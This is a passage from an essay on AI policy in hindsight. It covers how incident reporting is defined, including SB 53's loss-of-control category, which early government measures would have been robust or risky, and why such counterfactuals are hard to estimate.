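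How governments defined an incident would also have mattered a lot. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but its category for loss of control covers only cases that cause death or injury, so a hack that hurt nobody would have to qualify under another category. A work by Ortega, which Hatz reviewed, recommends that developers decide in advance which events count. Had governments started collecting incident reports in 2021, they would have had five years to discover such gaps, although most of the reports would have been about biased software and car crashes.

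### Robust measures, risky ones and guesses

A measure is robust here if it would have been worth having whether general AI was near or far, and whichever technique led to it. Recording forecasts, collecting reports of near misses and employing a few people who can test AI systems are all fairly robust. They are cheap, governments can easily change or end them, and they have ordinary uses. Research on verifying agreements is probably robust too, since methods for inspecting AI chips take years to develop and rivals would find it hard to reach an agreement without them.

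Binding limits on particular techniques would have been risky in 2017, because they would probably have targeted the wrong ones. A public campaign with dates attached would also have been risky, as would a plan for an international authority designed by one group of countries. Descriptions of general AI as a decisive weapon seem riskiest, because they give each government a reason to want it first. The risk community was therefore sensible to hold back on laws and campaigns. Its decision not to ask for an expert group is harder to defend, and the few researchers who did ask for something similar in 2019 did no visible harm.

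Any estimate of how much difference the robust measures would have made is mostly a guess. PoliSciData summarises work by Gary King and Langche Zeng, who found that some questions about what would have happened cannot be answered confidently because the historical record contains too little information. The record is too thin to show whether an OECD report would have pushed China or the United States to spend more on AI, whether ministers would have read it, or whether general AI companies would have grown more slowly if nobody had warned about their product. There is better evidence that a small group would have cost little, and that governments in 2023 had to find in a few months the experts they could have been consulting for years.
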